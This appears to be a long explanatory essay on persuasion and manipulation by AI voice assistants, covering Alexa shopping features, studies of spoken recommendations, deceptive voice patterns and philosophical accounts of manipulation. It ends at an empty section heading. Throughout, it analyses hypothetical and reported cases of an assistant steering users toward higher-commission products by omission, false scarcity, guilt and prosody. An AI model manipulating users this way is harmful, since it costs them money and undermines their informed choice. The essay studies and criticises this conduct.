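# Persuasion and Manipulation by AI Voice Assistants: Ethical Limits and Protections for Users

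## What can a voice agent do to influence a listener?

A voice agent is software that holds a spoken conversation and can answer questions, make recommendations or take actions. It can run on a smart speaker or a phone, or talk to people over a telephone call. Examples include Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant, as well as agents that take restaurant orders or make sales calls. Persuasion is a neutral term for influencing what someone believes or does through communication. Manipulation is influence that works on a person in a wrongful way, though philosophers disagree about what makes it wrongful. Both become pressing issues when a company earns money from the answers its voice agent gives.

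### Voice shopping in late 2026

In May 2026, Amazon merged Rufus, its typed shopping assistant, with Alexa+, the current version of its voice assistant, to form Alexa for Shopping. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who looks up a laptop in the app, sets a price alert, hears from an Echo speaker days later that the price has dropped, and tells Alexa to buy it.

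Amazon (2026) says that hundreds of millions of customers use the new Alexa. In October it began selling a speaker with a camera that can recognise a cereal box and help to reorder it. On Echo Show devices, which have screens, customers can shop the whole store by voice, touch or both, and Amazon offers to handle the entire purchase of some products from other retailers. Wilmot (2026) reported in *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday* that Echo owners can also book holidays through the travel company eDreams ODIGEO. Later that month, Mangalam (2026) counted over 100 new functions in *Amazon's Alexa can now manage shopping lists, subscriptions, and check refund status*, including managing subscriptions and gift lists. Sponsored products now appear in some Alexa+ conversations, in audio as well as on screen, according to Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean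 for advertisers?* (2026).

It is less clear how much people buy this way. Amazon has reported that when customers explore items with Alexa+, they make three times more purchases on the device than with the older Alexa. This is the company's own comparison, and early adopters of Alexa+ may already have been keener shoppers.

### What the designer sets

Most voice agents work in stages. A speech recogniser turns the user's words into text, a language model or fixed script supplies a reply, and a synthesiser turns the reply into sound. Some newer systems use a single model that takes in and produces audio. In both designs, the listener hears a synthetic voice, and someone has made choices about how it sounds.

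Some of those choices concern content: how many products the agent names, which comes first, and what reason it gives for naming it. Others concern prosody, meaning the pitch, pace, rhythm, stress and pauses of speech. Communications of the ACM's *Dark Patterned Voices Manipulate Users* adds finer adjustments, such as how a voice pronounces vowels. Still others concern the apparent speaker. A synthetic voice has no age or sex but sounds as though it has both, and companies have often written a character to match. Seymour, Zhan and colleagues (2023) note in *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* that Alexa describes itself as "female in character" and that an engineer described Google Assistant as "a young woman from Colorado".

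Suppose a cook asks a smart speaker for dishwasher tablets. Brand A costs £12 and pays the assistant's maker a 15% commission, or £1.80. Brand B costs £9, pays 5%, or £0.45, and suits the cook slightly better. If the cook buys brand A, the maker earns £1.35 more, and the cook pays £3 more for slightly worse tablets. A designer who wanted the extra £1.35 could have the agent favour brand A without saying anything false. The agent could name brand A first, in a warm voice, and then mention brand B quickly and flatly or leave it out. This is steering, which means moving a user toward an option for reasons other than the user's own needs.

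### Speech as a channel

On a screen, the cook would probably see both brands and their prices, £12 and £9, at once. A spoken answer gives its options one after another, and the listener cannot skim ahead. A speaker also has no visible buttons or menus, so it is hard to know what else one could have asked for. In *Exploring Deceptive Design Patterns in Voice Interfaces*, Owens, Gunawan and colleagues (2022) list both features among six properties of voice interfaces that a designer could exploit. They also point out that listeners cannot look away from a speaker and have to mute it or walk out of earshot.

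A voice agent often offers the listener only one option. In *Alexa, in you, I trust!*, Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) played 1,000 spoken shopping requests to an Echo in India and ran each search on Amazon's desktop site at the same time. Alexa typically named one product, gave a short reason such as "Amazon's Choice" or "a top result", and put the product in the customer's cart. For about 68% of the requests, the desktop site ranked at least one other product higher. The researchers then took 30 requests for which Alexa's product differed from the top desktop result and asked people which of the two they would rather buy. In about 73% of cases, people preferred the top desktop result. These figures describe an older Alexa in one country, and the comparison uses Amazon's own desktop ranking as the standard of relevance, which favors Amazon. They show that a single spoken answer can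 differ from the same shop's top result on a page, and that the listener has no way of noticing the difference.

In *AI-Assisted Shopping on Voice Assistants* (Mari, Mandelli and Algesheimer, 2025), 484 people bought batteries by speech through a custom Alexa app that imitated Amazon's own. The app kept offering alternatives for as long as the buyer said no, but half the participants took the first product offered, regardless of which brand the experimenters had put there. Those who heard fewer options were also more satisfied with their decision, so hearing few options may be part of the appeal of shopping by voice. But this is only a correlation, and people who disliked the first offer would naturally have both asked for more and enjoyed the process less.

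The other main difference is that listeners can't look back over speech as readers can over text. Munz, in *When a Voice Guides Our Choice*, compares speech to a waiter reciting the specials, which leaves the diner struggling to recall the first dish by the end. In one of his experiments, people reordering snack bars found their usual product unavailable and were offered a clearly better substitute, with larger bars and higher ratings. Most people who read the offer accepted it, but those who heard it were significantly less likely to.

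Other findings seem to conflict with this. *Not-so Easy Listening*, a working paper by Munz and Vicki Morwitz, describes fifteen experiments in which people shopping by voice chose recommended items more often than people who saw the same options in writing, though they also put off choosing more often. *Effective Recommendations Are Better Heard Than Seen* (Reese, 2023) describes a series of Stanford studies in which people were more likely to follow short recommendations for brownies, blenders and beer when they heard them, even in a computer-generated voice. The effect was small. It also occurred with written recommendations when each word vanished from the screen shortly after it appeared, so the researchers attributed it to a sense of urgency about disappearing information.

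How much the listener has to remember may explain these results. "Try the pale ale" takes almost no memory, but judging whether a new snack bar is better than the old one requires remembering two sets of figures, which is hard when they are spoken. Speech therefore probably makes a plain recommendation more effective and a comparison less effective. If a voice agent recommends brand A, the listener is a little more likely to accept and a little less likely to work out that brand B is the better buy. Munz tested stating the comparison outright, as in "£3 less than the other one", and listeners coped much better.

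Voice seems to impair people's judgment of prices most. *Splurging with Alexa* (Park, Han and Sela, 2026) reports eleven studies of whether people pay for upgrades when a voice agent offers them. In one, 218 students imagined ordering an iPad and chose between 14-day shipping for $2.75 and 2-day shipping for $11.75. Of those who ordered by voice, 51.9% chose the faster shipping, compared with 23.8% of those who used a typed chatbot with the identical script and 23.2% of those who used an ordinary webpage. The increase therefore came from the use of voice rather than from the conversational format.

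A second experiment, about a box of chocolates, suggests why. In a quiz afterwards, listeners recognised fewer of the prices than readers did (an average of 1.35 correct answers against 2.47), but the two groups recognised the flavours equally well. A benefit like "next-day delivery" sounds good by itself, whereas people have to compare a price with something. In a supplementary study, the effect appeared when people listened and replied by keyboard or mouse, but not when they read and replied aloud, which again suggests that it comes from hearing the information rather than from speaking.

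These results call for caution because most of the participants were students and several of the purchases were imaginary. When students spent real money on coffee, 74.1% of the voice group and 60.0% of the webpage group chose the more expensive combination with a snack, a difference just short of statistical significance. The shipping result did appear again in another study with real incentives (44.4% against 30.0%). Park and colleagues also had data on 15,585 households that rented films through their televisions. After a household began using the voice assistant, the average price of each film it rented was about 22% higher, but households chose when to start, so the assistant may not have caused the increase.

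In a study of 115 people, 62.9% paid for faster shipping when a voice agent made the offer, compared with 39.5% when a person read the same script over an audio call. Park and colleagues think that people find voice agents rigid and brace themselves for misunderstandings, which uses up attention. If so, the gap may shrink as voice agents become more fluent, though nobody has yet shown whether it does.

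All these participants were also sitting down and paying attention to the task. *Towards Detecting and Mitigating Cognitive Bias in Spoken Conversational Search* (2024) points out that people turn to speech when they cannot read, for instance while driving, cooking or exercising. It found little research on how biases in judgement operate when the answer comes by voice alone. Someone who is cooking has less attention to spare than a student in a laboratory, so the laboratory figures may well understate the problem.

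### Surface cues and social habits

The elaboration likelihood model, a standard psychological account that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, distinguishes two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. On the central route, a person weighs the reasons offered, while on the peripheral route they rely on surface cues, such as how expert or likeable the speaker seems. The textbook chapter Macmillan's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* explains that the route depends on the person's motivation and ability to think about the message. Few people care enough about dishwasher tablets to deliberate over them, and a cook with a pan on the heat could not deliberate for long anyway. The model therefore predicts that a confident tone or the phrase "a top result" will influence the cook more than it would someone choosing a car at a desk.

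Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) reject the idea of two routes to persuasion. They argue for a single process, in which cues and arguments both serve as evidence and differ mainly in how much effort they take to use. The dispute changes little for the cook, because on either view the evidence that is easiest to take in has the most influence when attention is scarce.

A voice also triggers social habits. People automatically apply social rules and gender stereotypes to computers, according to earlier research summarised in Seymour and colleagues' review of 117 papers on voice assistants. They may be polite to a machine, or assume it is as competent as they would expect a person with that voice to be. Their trust can then stop reflecting how well the agent performs. Smit Desai, a researcher quoted by Communications of the ACM, worries about users who trust an agent because of an emotional connection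 with it rather than because of what it can do.

It is unclear how far social presence explains purchases. If it were what made people pay for upgrades, a live human voice should have worked at least as well as a synthetic one, but in the shipping study it did worse. The evidence is also geographically narrow. Of the 85 studies for which the review could identify where participants were from, 94% drew solely or mostly on people in North America and Europe. People elsewhere may well differ in how they defer to a voice that sounds older, female or official.

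### Nudges and deceptive patterns

Designers and regulators call one way of using such weaknesses a nudge. A nudge presents a choice so that people are more likely to pick one option, without removing the others or changing prices. The most common kind is a default, which is what happens unless the user objects. For example, Alexa sets a default when it puts a product in the cart and asks whether to order it, and declining takes more effort than saying yes.

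A deceptive pattern, also called a dark pattern, is an interface design that benefits the designer by leading users into choices they would not otherwise make. Owens and colleagues found an example on an Echo Dot in 2022. A new user could join Amazon Prime, the company's paid membership, by voice, but anyone who asked to cancel by voice had to go to the website. The researchers acknowledge that the limits of an audio interface, rather than a wish to trap people, may explain this, but they still consider it manipulative because joining by voice worked well.

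They also invented a pattern that is only possible with a voice. When a user asks to cancel a membership, the agent lists its benefits at normal volume and then quietly gives the instructions for cancelling. The team played audio clips of this and other exchanges to 93 smart-speaker users. Across the six dialogues that the team considered deceptive, 41% of ratings were "problematic" or worse and 44% were "unproblematic" or better. Some listeners missed the trick; one rated the quiet instructions as very unproblematic because the words were understandable. Of those who heard the version with the drop in volume, 37.5% objected to it, compared with 25% of those who heard the same words at an even volume. That difference could easily be due to chance, since only 20 to 25 people rated each dialogue.

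The two terms overlap, as the tablet example shows. If the speaker puts brand B in the cart, the default saves the cook some trouble and £3. If it puts brand A there because of the £1.80, the cook hears the same sentence in the same voice and is just as free to say no. The second default is a deceptive pattern because the cook would have chosen brand B if they had seen both brands and both prices.

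## Where does persuasion end and manipulation begin?

A default that puts brand A in the cart costs the cook £3, but losing money does not by itself make someone a victim of manipulation, since a shop that openly overcharges also costs its customers money. "Manipulation" describes how an influence works, and philosophers usually place it between rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion offers people reasons to consider, while coercion leaves them no acceptable alternative, as a mugger does with a gun. Plenty of harmless influence also lies between the two. Someone who dresses up for a job interview neither argues with the interviewer nor threatens them, and hardly anyone would object.

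The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry that the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of what makes them wrong. One could answer both at a stroke by defining manipulation as wrongful influence. Most philosophers avoid this, because such a definition does not tell anyone which facts to look for. A more useful definition would apply to a particular sentence, such as one of these four that the smart speaker might say to the cook:

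- A true reason: "Brand A dissolves completely on a quick wash." It does, and the cook sometimes runs a quick wash.
- A false claim of scarcity: "There are only two boxes of brand A left." The warehouse is full.
- Silence about the cheaper brand: "I found brand A for £12. Shall I order it?"
- An appeal to guilt, after the cook has asked for something cheaper: "Your children eat off those plates. Are you sure you want to save £3 on them?"

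### Getting around someone's reason

A common view is that manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to deliberate. The usual example is subliminal advertising, which would do this if a message too brief to notice could make people buy Coke. But it almost certainly has nothing like that power, and few other influences come close to bypassing deliberation. A child who nags for a new phone, or a friend who sulks until he gets his way, doesn't stop people from deliberating, yet most of us would call both manipulative.

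Widening the definition to cover every influence that is not rational makes it too broad. Graphic pictures of what smoking does may tell a smoker nothing new, and asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end appeals largely to feeling, but neither is obviously manipulative. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds that people often accept what others tell them because they trust the source, without consciously weighing it. A cook who believes the speaker about the quick wash does this. Defenders of the view can plausibly reply that reason includes fitting emotions as well as arguments, but they then need a way to tell fitting emotions from unfitting ones, which is close to the problem they started with.

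Some recent versions drop the idea of bypassing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo thinks that a manipulator works through the target's reasoning, intentionally interfering with the person's efforts to respond to their reasons so that they do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. This account fits the false claim of scarcity much better. The cook who hears that two boxes are left reasons well from a false premise to the conclusion that they should buy now. Renzo's view doesn't settle which reasons count when what is prudent, what is moral and what seems sensible to the person at the time differ.

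Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who developed the idea of nudges with the economist Richard Thaler, treats manipulation as a matter of degree. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) quotes his view that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" the target's "capacity for reflection and deliberation". By this definition, a nutrition label is clearly not manipulative, and neither would be an agent that read out both brands with their prices.

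The word "sufficiently" makes Sunstein's definition vague. He allows that hidden manipulation might be justified to rescue a kidnapping victim. Susser and colleagues argue that if tricking the kidnapper is justified, the rescuers seem to have appealed to his deliberation as much as they ought to, so by the definition they haven't manipulated him. One could answer that "sufficiently" means enough for the person to make up their own mind, whether or not they deserve the chance. Sunstein responds in a 2025 book that he doubts the everyday concept has a precise definition, and that an approximate one will do for a legal right against manipulation. But the vagueness matters for the cook, because most people want to buy dishwasher tablets with almost no reflection, and an agent that made them deliberate properly would be a nuisance.

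### Influence that the person cannot see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think manipulation depends on whether people are aware of an influence, not on whether the influence is rational. Their paper *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". An influence is covert if the person is not conscious of it and could not easily become conscious of it by asking what was affecting their decision. Their longer paper treats covertness as the only strict requirement, exploiting a weakness as the usual method, and tailoring the influence to one person as an aggravating factor.

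They argue for this with two cases about someone who loves martinis but should not drink. In one, friends who want company openly tempt the person with the finest martinis. In the other, friends who know that the person worries about gaining weight quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol, expecting the person to see them and stay sober. Susser and colleagues say that only the second group manipulates, even though the articles lead to a better decision. The person could recognize the martinis as a temptation and resist, but did not know that the articles were meant to influence them.

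Sunstein objects that it is hard to say exactly what must be disclosed. When a government puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets, must it also explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser and colleagues reply that people act on reliable assumptions, and that an influence is hidden when it makes those assumptions false. Smokers can guess that health officials want them to quit. If they learned that the alcohol industry had bribed the officials to turn smokers into drinkers, they would rightly feel manipulated, even though the pictures were the same. Similarly, a cook who asks a voice agent for tablets may well assume that it names brand A because the brand is a good match. If the agent names it for the £1.80, then even its true remark about quick washes relies on a false assumption.

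Open manipulation is the obvious challenge to this account. Many philosophers count a blatant guilt trip as manipulative. Moti Gorin describes an employee who openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to relapse so that he can beat her to a promotion. Klenk adds the examples of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, even though buyers know why, and a subscription service that makes cancelling so tiresome that people give up.

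Susser and colleagues answer that people in such cases keep control of their decisions. If they cannot resist, the influence is coercion, and if they can, they have been moved by bad reasons. In the shorter paper, they also suggest that many open guilt trips are failed attempts at hidden ones. That may be true of a clumsy relative's guilt trips, but the cancellation process works on people who see precisely what it is for. Calling the process coercion also stretches the word, since a determined customer does manage to cancel. Klenk has a moral worry as well. If manipulation has to be hidden, then exposing it ends it, which makes it tempting to tell customers to be more alert instead of restraining the company.

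### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

In his own account, published in 1996, Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to whatever matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago is the model manipulator because he gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. The false claim of scarcity does the same on a small scale by giving the cook a false belief about the warehouse and, with it, a sense of hurry.

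Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes this as an influencer-centred account. In the 1996 version, even the standard is the influencer's own, so a shop assistant who sincerely believes the tablets are running out does not manipulate anyone by saying so. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, prefer an objective standard, under which what matters is whether the belief or emotion really is faulty.

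The martini cases count against this account if one shares the intuitions behind them. On those intuitions, the friends with the drinks are manipulating the person because they create a desire the person has no good reason to have, while the friends with the articles are not, because they supply true and relevant facts. Susser and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion in both cases. Someone who would resent the friends' scheme will probably agree with Susser and colleagues, and someone who would be grateful for the facts will probably agree with Noggle. I doubt any further fact settles the disagreement.

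The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as serious another objection to defining manipulation as trickery, which is that nagging, peer pressure and charm need not trick anybody. Some philosophers respond by counting pressure as a second kind of manipulation, but this does not explain what pressure and trickery have in common. Noggle instead defined manipulation as inducing a mistake, in 2020 and again in 2025. He counts acting against one's own better judgement as a mistake, and argues that manipulative pressure works by causing it. An example would be a cook who agrees to brand A the third time they are asked, while still thinking brand B is the better buy. The definition is harder to apply to a cook who gives in to the same nagging after deciding that peace and quiet is worth £3, because it is hard to identify a mistake in that decision.

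### Indifference to reasons

Klenk counts influence as manipulative, even without hiding or trickery, if it aims at some effect and the influencer did not choose the means out of a wish to reveal reasons to the person. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) called this "carelessness". He later changed the term to "indifference" because manipulators often plan with great care and are careless only about whether they give people good reasons.

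The account works best for automated design. Some software shows different versions of a page to different visitors and automatically keeps whichever sells most. That version may contain a deceptive pattern that nobody asked for. The person who switched the software on wanted sales and did not plan to trick anyone, so the intention that Noggle's definition requires is hard to find, though the indifference is clear. The account also fits the estate agent with the cookies, since the smell gives buyers no information about the house.

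But the definition may cover too much. A candidate who wears a suit to an interview is trying to make an impression, not reveal reasons, so the definition seems to make the suit manipulative. Yet Klenk himself uses the suit as an example of influence that is not persuasion, coercion or manipulation. He also admits that the definition might count every generative AI system as manipulative, which would make it useless for telling good systems from bad ones. He suggests comparing what the system said with what it would have said to this person if its aim had been to reveal reasons, and treating any difference as a sign of indifference. A system with that aim would surely have mentioned that brand B costs £3 less, but it would not have read out forty other brands. Somebody therefore has to decide how much a helpful answer would contain when the listener has to hear all of it.

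### Definitions written for AI

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, mainly at Google DeepMind, proposes a definition of manipulation based on what an AI system produces. It treats rational persuasion and manipulation as two kinds of persuasion. Output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what users do, believe or prefer by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decisions. The paper quotes an earlier definition by Daniel Susser, one of its co-authors, but its own requires neither covertness nor intention. It covers only text, though the researchers expect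 parts of their scheme to extend to voice.

They admit that the two kinds are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite sound evidence about exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session. A voice agent could do the same by following the true remark about quick washes with the one about the children's plates.

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish between harm in the process of persuasion and harm in its outcome. Someone might give good reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal when nobody knows the child is allergic to it, and the harm would then be only in the outcome. With the tablets, the true remark about quick washes could cause a harm of outcome if it led the cook to spend £3 more and regret it. The false claim of scarcity is a harm of process even if the cook turns out to love brand A. This distinction is useful for a company that measures only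 refunds and complaints, because those would reveal some of the bad outcomes but hardly any of the bad processes.

Manipulation can count as a harm even when nobody ends up worse off. The usual reason given is that it undermines autonomy, a person's ability to run their own life. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. Most people would think the friend was justified. Many would also think another way would have been better, which suggests that manipulation counts against an action even when something else outweighs it.

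Not everyone accepts this. Sarah Buss points out that people who have been manipulated still make their own choices, and that courtship would be impossible without a fair amount of manipulation. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that when it seems wrong, the manipulator has violated some other right. If Gibert is correct, the false claim of scarcity is easy to condemn because it is a lie. Silence about brand B is much harder to condemn, because we would first have to show that the cook had a right to hear about it.

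Carroll and colleagues (2023), cited by El-Sayed and colleagues, identify four aspects of AI manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. In the tablet example, intent is difficult to check, but the other three are simple. The maker has an incentive of £1.35, the harm to the cook is £3 and slightly worse tablets, and the influence is covert if the agent never mentions brand B.

### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

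Suppose the speaker's maker has its software try two scripts on 1,000 cooks each and keep whichever earns more commission. The first script names both brands and their prices. With it, 300 cooks buy brand A and 700 buy brand B, which earns the maker £540 plus £315, or £855. The second script names only brand A. Half the cooks decline and buy nothing, but the other 500 buy brand A, which earns £900. The software therefore keeps the second script because it earns £45 more. Nobody at the company decided to hide brand B, and the software only compared commissions.

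The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several responses to cases like this. One could deny that manipulation requires intention, or accept that it does and conclude that this is not manipulation. Some philosophers say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or that their influence is merely "manipulation-like". One could also blame the designer for not taking enough care to prevent such influence.

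Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires intention. They argue that people know all sorts of hidden causes affect them and do not feel robbed of their decisions by accidents, but do not expect someone to be meddling. That is a fair description of how it feels to be manipulated, but requiring intention has an awkward result. If two cooks heard the same words, bought the same tablets and lost the same £3, only the one whose script was written by a person would have been manipulated.

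People can manipulate others without consciously intending to. Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and it seems right to call this manipulative, although Joan doesn't consciously intend it. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough for manipulation that a person aims to get others to do what he or she wants and is reckless about how. This description fits the maker of the speaker rather well. If Baron's standard is right for people, a machine's lack of conscious intentions is less of an obstacle to calling it manipulative than it first appears.

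The maker's intentions can be enough to make an agent's behavior manipulative. If an employee writes the silent script to keep brand B out of sight, the employee is using the agent as a tool, and we don't need to settle any question about machine minds. In the commission experiment, the maker intended only to earn more. But once someone at the company reads the winning script, understands why it wins and leaves it running, that is only slightly different from writing it. A company could deliberately avoid reading its scripts, but it would be odd if that put it in a better position.

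Susser and colleagues say that intending to manipulate someone is not enough. Nobody has been manipulated until the attempt succeeds, just as nobody has been deceived until they believe something false. A cook who always buys brand A is unaffected when a voice assistant doesn't mention brand B. Since we can rarely find out what each customer would otherwise have done, they turn to "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. This seems to me the most workable standard for a voice agent, because it requires no theory of machine intention and no knowledge of each cook's mind. A maker that rewards its software only for earning commission should expect it to learn, sooner or later, to leave out brand B.

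### Verdicts on the four lines

To compare the accounts fairly, I assume the cook knows that the maker earns commission and that this affects what the speaker recommends. I also assume the maker picked each line because it sells brand A. The table gives the answer I think each account implies to the question "Is this manipulation?"

| Account | True reason | False scarcity | Silence about brand B | Guilt |
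|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | No | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trickery | No | Yes | Yes, if meant to mislead | Yes |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Definition for AI output | No | Yes | Unclear | Probably |

Only the false claim of scarcity gets the same answer throughout. The "yes" for the true reason is hard to accept, because the quick wash is relevant, the statement is correct, and a friend with no commission might well have said the same. Klenk's comparison with what a reason-revealing agent would say softens the verdict, since that agent would probably have mentioned the quick wash too. But it would also have given the price of brand B.

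The accounts divide differently over the guilt line. It is clearly acceptable only on the hidden influence account, since the cook can easily hear what the speaker is doing. On the trickery account it is manipulative because the guilt is unwarranted, as brand B cleans the children's plates at least as well. If brand B had left a harmful residue, a little guilt might have been fitting, and the same words might have been a reasonable warning.

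The answers in the table also depend on the cook knowing about the commission. If the cook doesn't know, the answers for hidden influence change to "yes" for both the true reason and the guilt, for the same reason as with the bribed health officials. The other answers stay roughly the same. Telling people about a commission can therefore resolve the complaint that an agent's influence is hidden without resolving the other complaints.

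Omission matters most in practice because a spoken answer has to leave out nearly everything. Dash and colleagues found that Alexa typically named a single product, and brevity is a legitimate reason to do so. One way to tell brevity from concealment is to ask what the assistant would say if the commissions were reversed. If an assistant that names only brand A would then name only brand B, brevity doesn't explain why it left out brand B.

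### How users and practitioners judge

Ordinary users and specialists draw the line in different places. In a survey of 93 people by Owens and colleagues, respondents objected in 8% of ratings to spoken dialogues that the researchers considered harmless, and in 41% to the supposedly deceptive ones. Objections to the supposedly deceptive dialogues varied widely. When a user asked which apps were installed and the assistant recommended other apps instead, 71% objected, but only 8% objected when the assistant played a notification sound so that the user would ask about it.

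The dialogue closest to the tablet example concerned the weather. A user asked for a particular weather app, and the assistant replied that it could answer questions about the weather itself and asked whether they were sure. Of the people who heard this, 52% found it problematic, while others thought the assistant was being helpful by offering a choice. Nobody objected to a version in which the assistant just opened the app. So few people rated each dialogue that the exact percentages mean little, but a gap of that size is unlikely to be chance.

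Some people who saw nothing wrong had not noticed the trick. In one dialogue the assistant opened an app with a name similar to the one requested, and a participant described this as a typical interaction. Others noticed the trick but did not mind, including one who found the cancellation dialogue pushy but said this was normal when cancelling a subscription online. A few did not seem to realise that a designer could have designed the dialogue differently. Owens and colleagues also found that people who considered a dialogue realistic were less likely to object to it, which fits their suspicion that users have grown accustomed to such treatment.

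Of the 93 respondents, 22 said a voice assistant had at some point seemed to be trying to trick, manipulate or deceive them. One had asked Alexa for the best grill cleaner, and it replied with a brand, a price and an offer to order it. These 22 tended to judge the dialogues more harshly than the others did. The survey does not show whether experience had taught them to spot such tricks, or whether suspicious people both remember more tricks and object to more of them.

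The researchers also did not ask whether the dialogues were manipulative. They chose the word "problematic" to include things that were merely annoying. The survey's results are therefore weak evidence about the concept of manipulation. They are also weak evidence that a design is harmless, because on the hidden-influence account, the target of a successful manipulation would not object to it.

Specialists talk more about false impressions than about sales tactics. For *Listening to the Voices*, Mildner, Cooney and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 people, of whom 17 studied or built conversational systems and ten used them at least weekly. Some questions drew on five features of deceptive patterns on websites, including covertness and hiding information. The interviews covered typed chatbots as well as voice assistants, so the answers may not be specific to speech.

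Several of the researchers and practitioners wanted machines to make clear that they are machines. One researcher said that projecting something unreal undermines trust, and a practitioner suggested a kind of watermark for artificial speakers. Another practitioner saw no problem, saying that people can easily tell a human from a device that talks like one. The frequent users were less sure. One said a phone's assistant was like having a friend in one's pocket, and another had watched elderly relatives treat the machine as human. These worries are closest to Noggle's account, because the complaint is that the system encourages a belief or an attachment that does not fit what it is.

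Practitioners also complained that they had almost no design guidelines made for conversation and had to borrow from those made for screens. A designer working this way can produce a deceptive pattern without meaning to, which is another reason not to make the line between persuasion and manipulation depend entirely on intention. Mildner and colleagues recruited their specialists largely through their own professional networks, so the interviews are evidence of what some thoughtful people in the field worry about, but not of how common those worries are.

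Klenk gives a reason not to let users decide what counts as manipulation. An AI system could gradually convince its users that covert influence is a legitimate form of persuasion, and their approval would not make it legitimate. Developers face the same difficulty when they train a model on people's ratings of how manipulative its answers are. The training can only be as good as the raters' ability to recognise manipulation, and people have a poor record of recognising it.

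## How much does the sound of a voice change what people choose?

The maker of the smart speaker could try to sell more of brand A by changing the voice that gives the recommendation, without changing the words. It could make the voice warmer or slower, or replace a young man's voice with a middle-aged woman's. Researchers have tested changes like these by playing people the same or nearly the same words in different synthetic voices. Two of the experiments also had groups who read text.

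Some researchers asked listeners whether a voice sounded convincing or truthful, and others recorded what listeners chose. The assistant's maker earns commission only on what people choose, and ratings of a voice predict those choices poorly.

### Cheerful, neutral and gloomy voices

Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*, asked 335 people in the United States to imagine checking product reviews through a voice assistant. Each person heard six short reviews of household products, such as dishwasher soap, in one type of voice, and said after each review how likely they were to buy the product. A cheerful voice read only favourable reviews, a sad or frustrated voice read only unfavourable ones, and a neutral voice read both kinds. At the end, people rated how compelling and how convincing the voice was. The voice's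 persuasiveness score was the average of these two ratings.

Listeners found the cheerful and neutral voices more persuasive than the gloomy ones. Even bad reviews were more persuasive in a neutral voice than in a sad one. The finding is therefore mostly that a gloomy tone makes a voice less persuasive, and a speaker meant to sell tablets would be unlikely to use that tone.

To connect these ratings with purchases, the researchers used mediation analysis to separate the indirect effect of tone, which runs through how persuasive the voice seemed, from the rest of its effect. The outcome was how far people went along with the review, by buying after praise or holding back after criticism. In their model, a one-step change in tone goes with a rise of 0.56 in persuasiveness, and each point of persuasiveness goes with a rise of 0.21 in the outcome. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect,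 0.56 × 0.21 ≈ 0.12.

The model also includes a direct path from tone to the outcome, which covers any effect of tone besides changing how persuasive the voice seems. That path is −0.26, more than twice the size of the 0.12, and the two add up to −0.14. Taken at face value, the tone that made a voice seem more persuasive made people slightly less likely overall to follow the review. Pias and colleagues base their conclusion that persuasive tones lead people to follow recommendations on the 0.12 alone.

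The paper does not explain the −0.26 or state which tone is the model's baseline. Perhaps some listeners distrusted enthusiasm. One found an enthusiastic voice "suspicious that it's selling something", and another liked a neutral voice because it seemed unbiased. The figure could also result from the study's design. The cheerful voice never read a bad review and the gloomy voice never read a good one, so the model may not be able to separate the effect of tone from the effect of the kind of review.

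The 0.21 is also weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers assigned voices at random, but they could not randomly assign how convincing people found them. People rated the voice only after saying what they would buy, so someone who liked a product may have rated the voice more generously. The purchases were imaginary, so nobody stood to lose money by trusting a pleasant voice. Nobody heard a cheerful voice describe a bad product, which is where a seller would have the most to gain.

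An earlier experiment gives another reason to doubt that a persuasive-sounding voice changes behaviour. Dubiel, Oplustil Gallegos and colleagues (2020), in *Persuasive Synthetic Speech*, built one male voice from recordings of professional debaters and another from audiobooks. Twenty-six people then booked flights through a spoken agent, while a hidden operator chose its replies. Whichever flight a person picked, the agent mentioned a possible problem with the airline, such as a strike, and suggested considering another flight.

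People rated the debating voice as clearly more truthful and more involved than the audiobook voice, but they took each voice's advice 21 times out of 52. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of almost 20 percentage points in either direction, so it does not show that the two voices were equally effective.

### Authoritative, urgent and emotional voices

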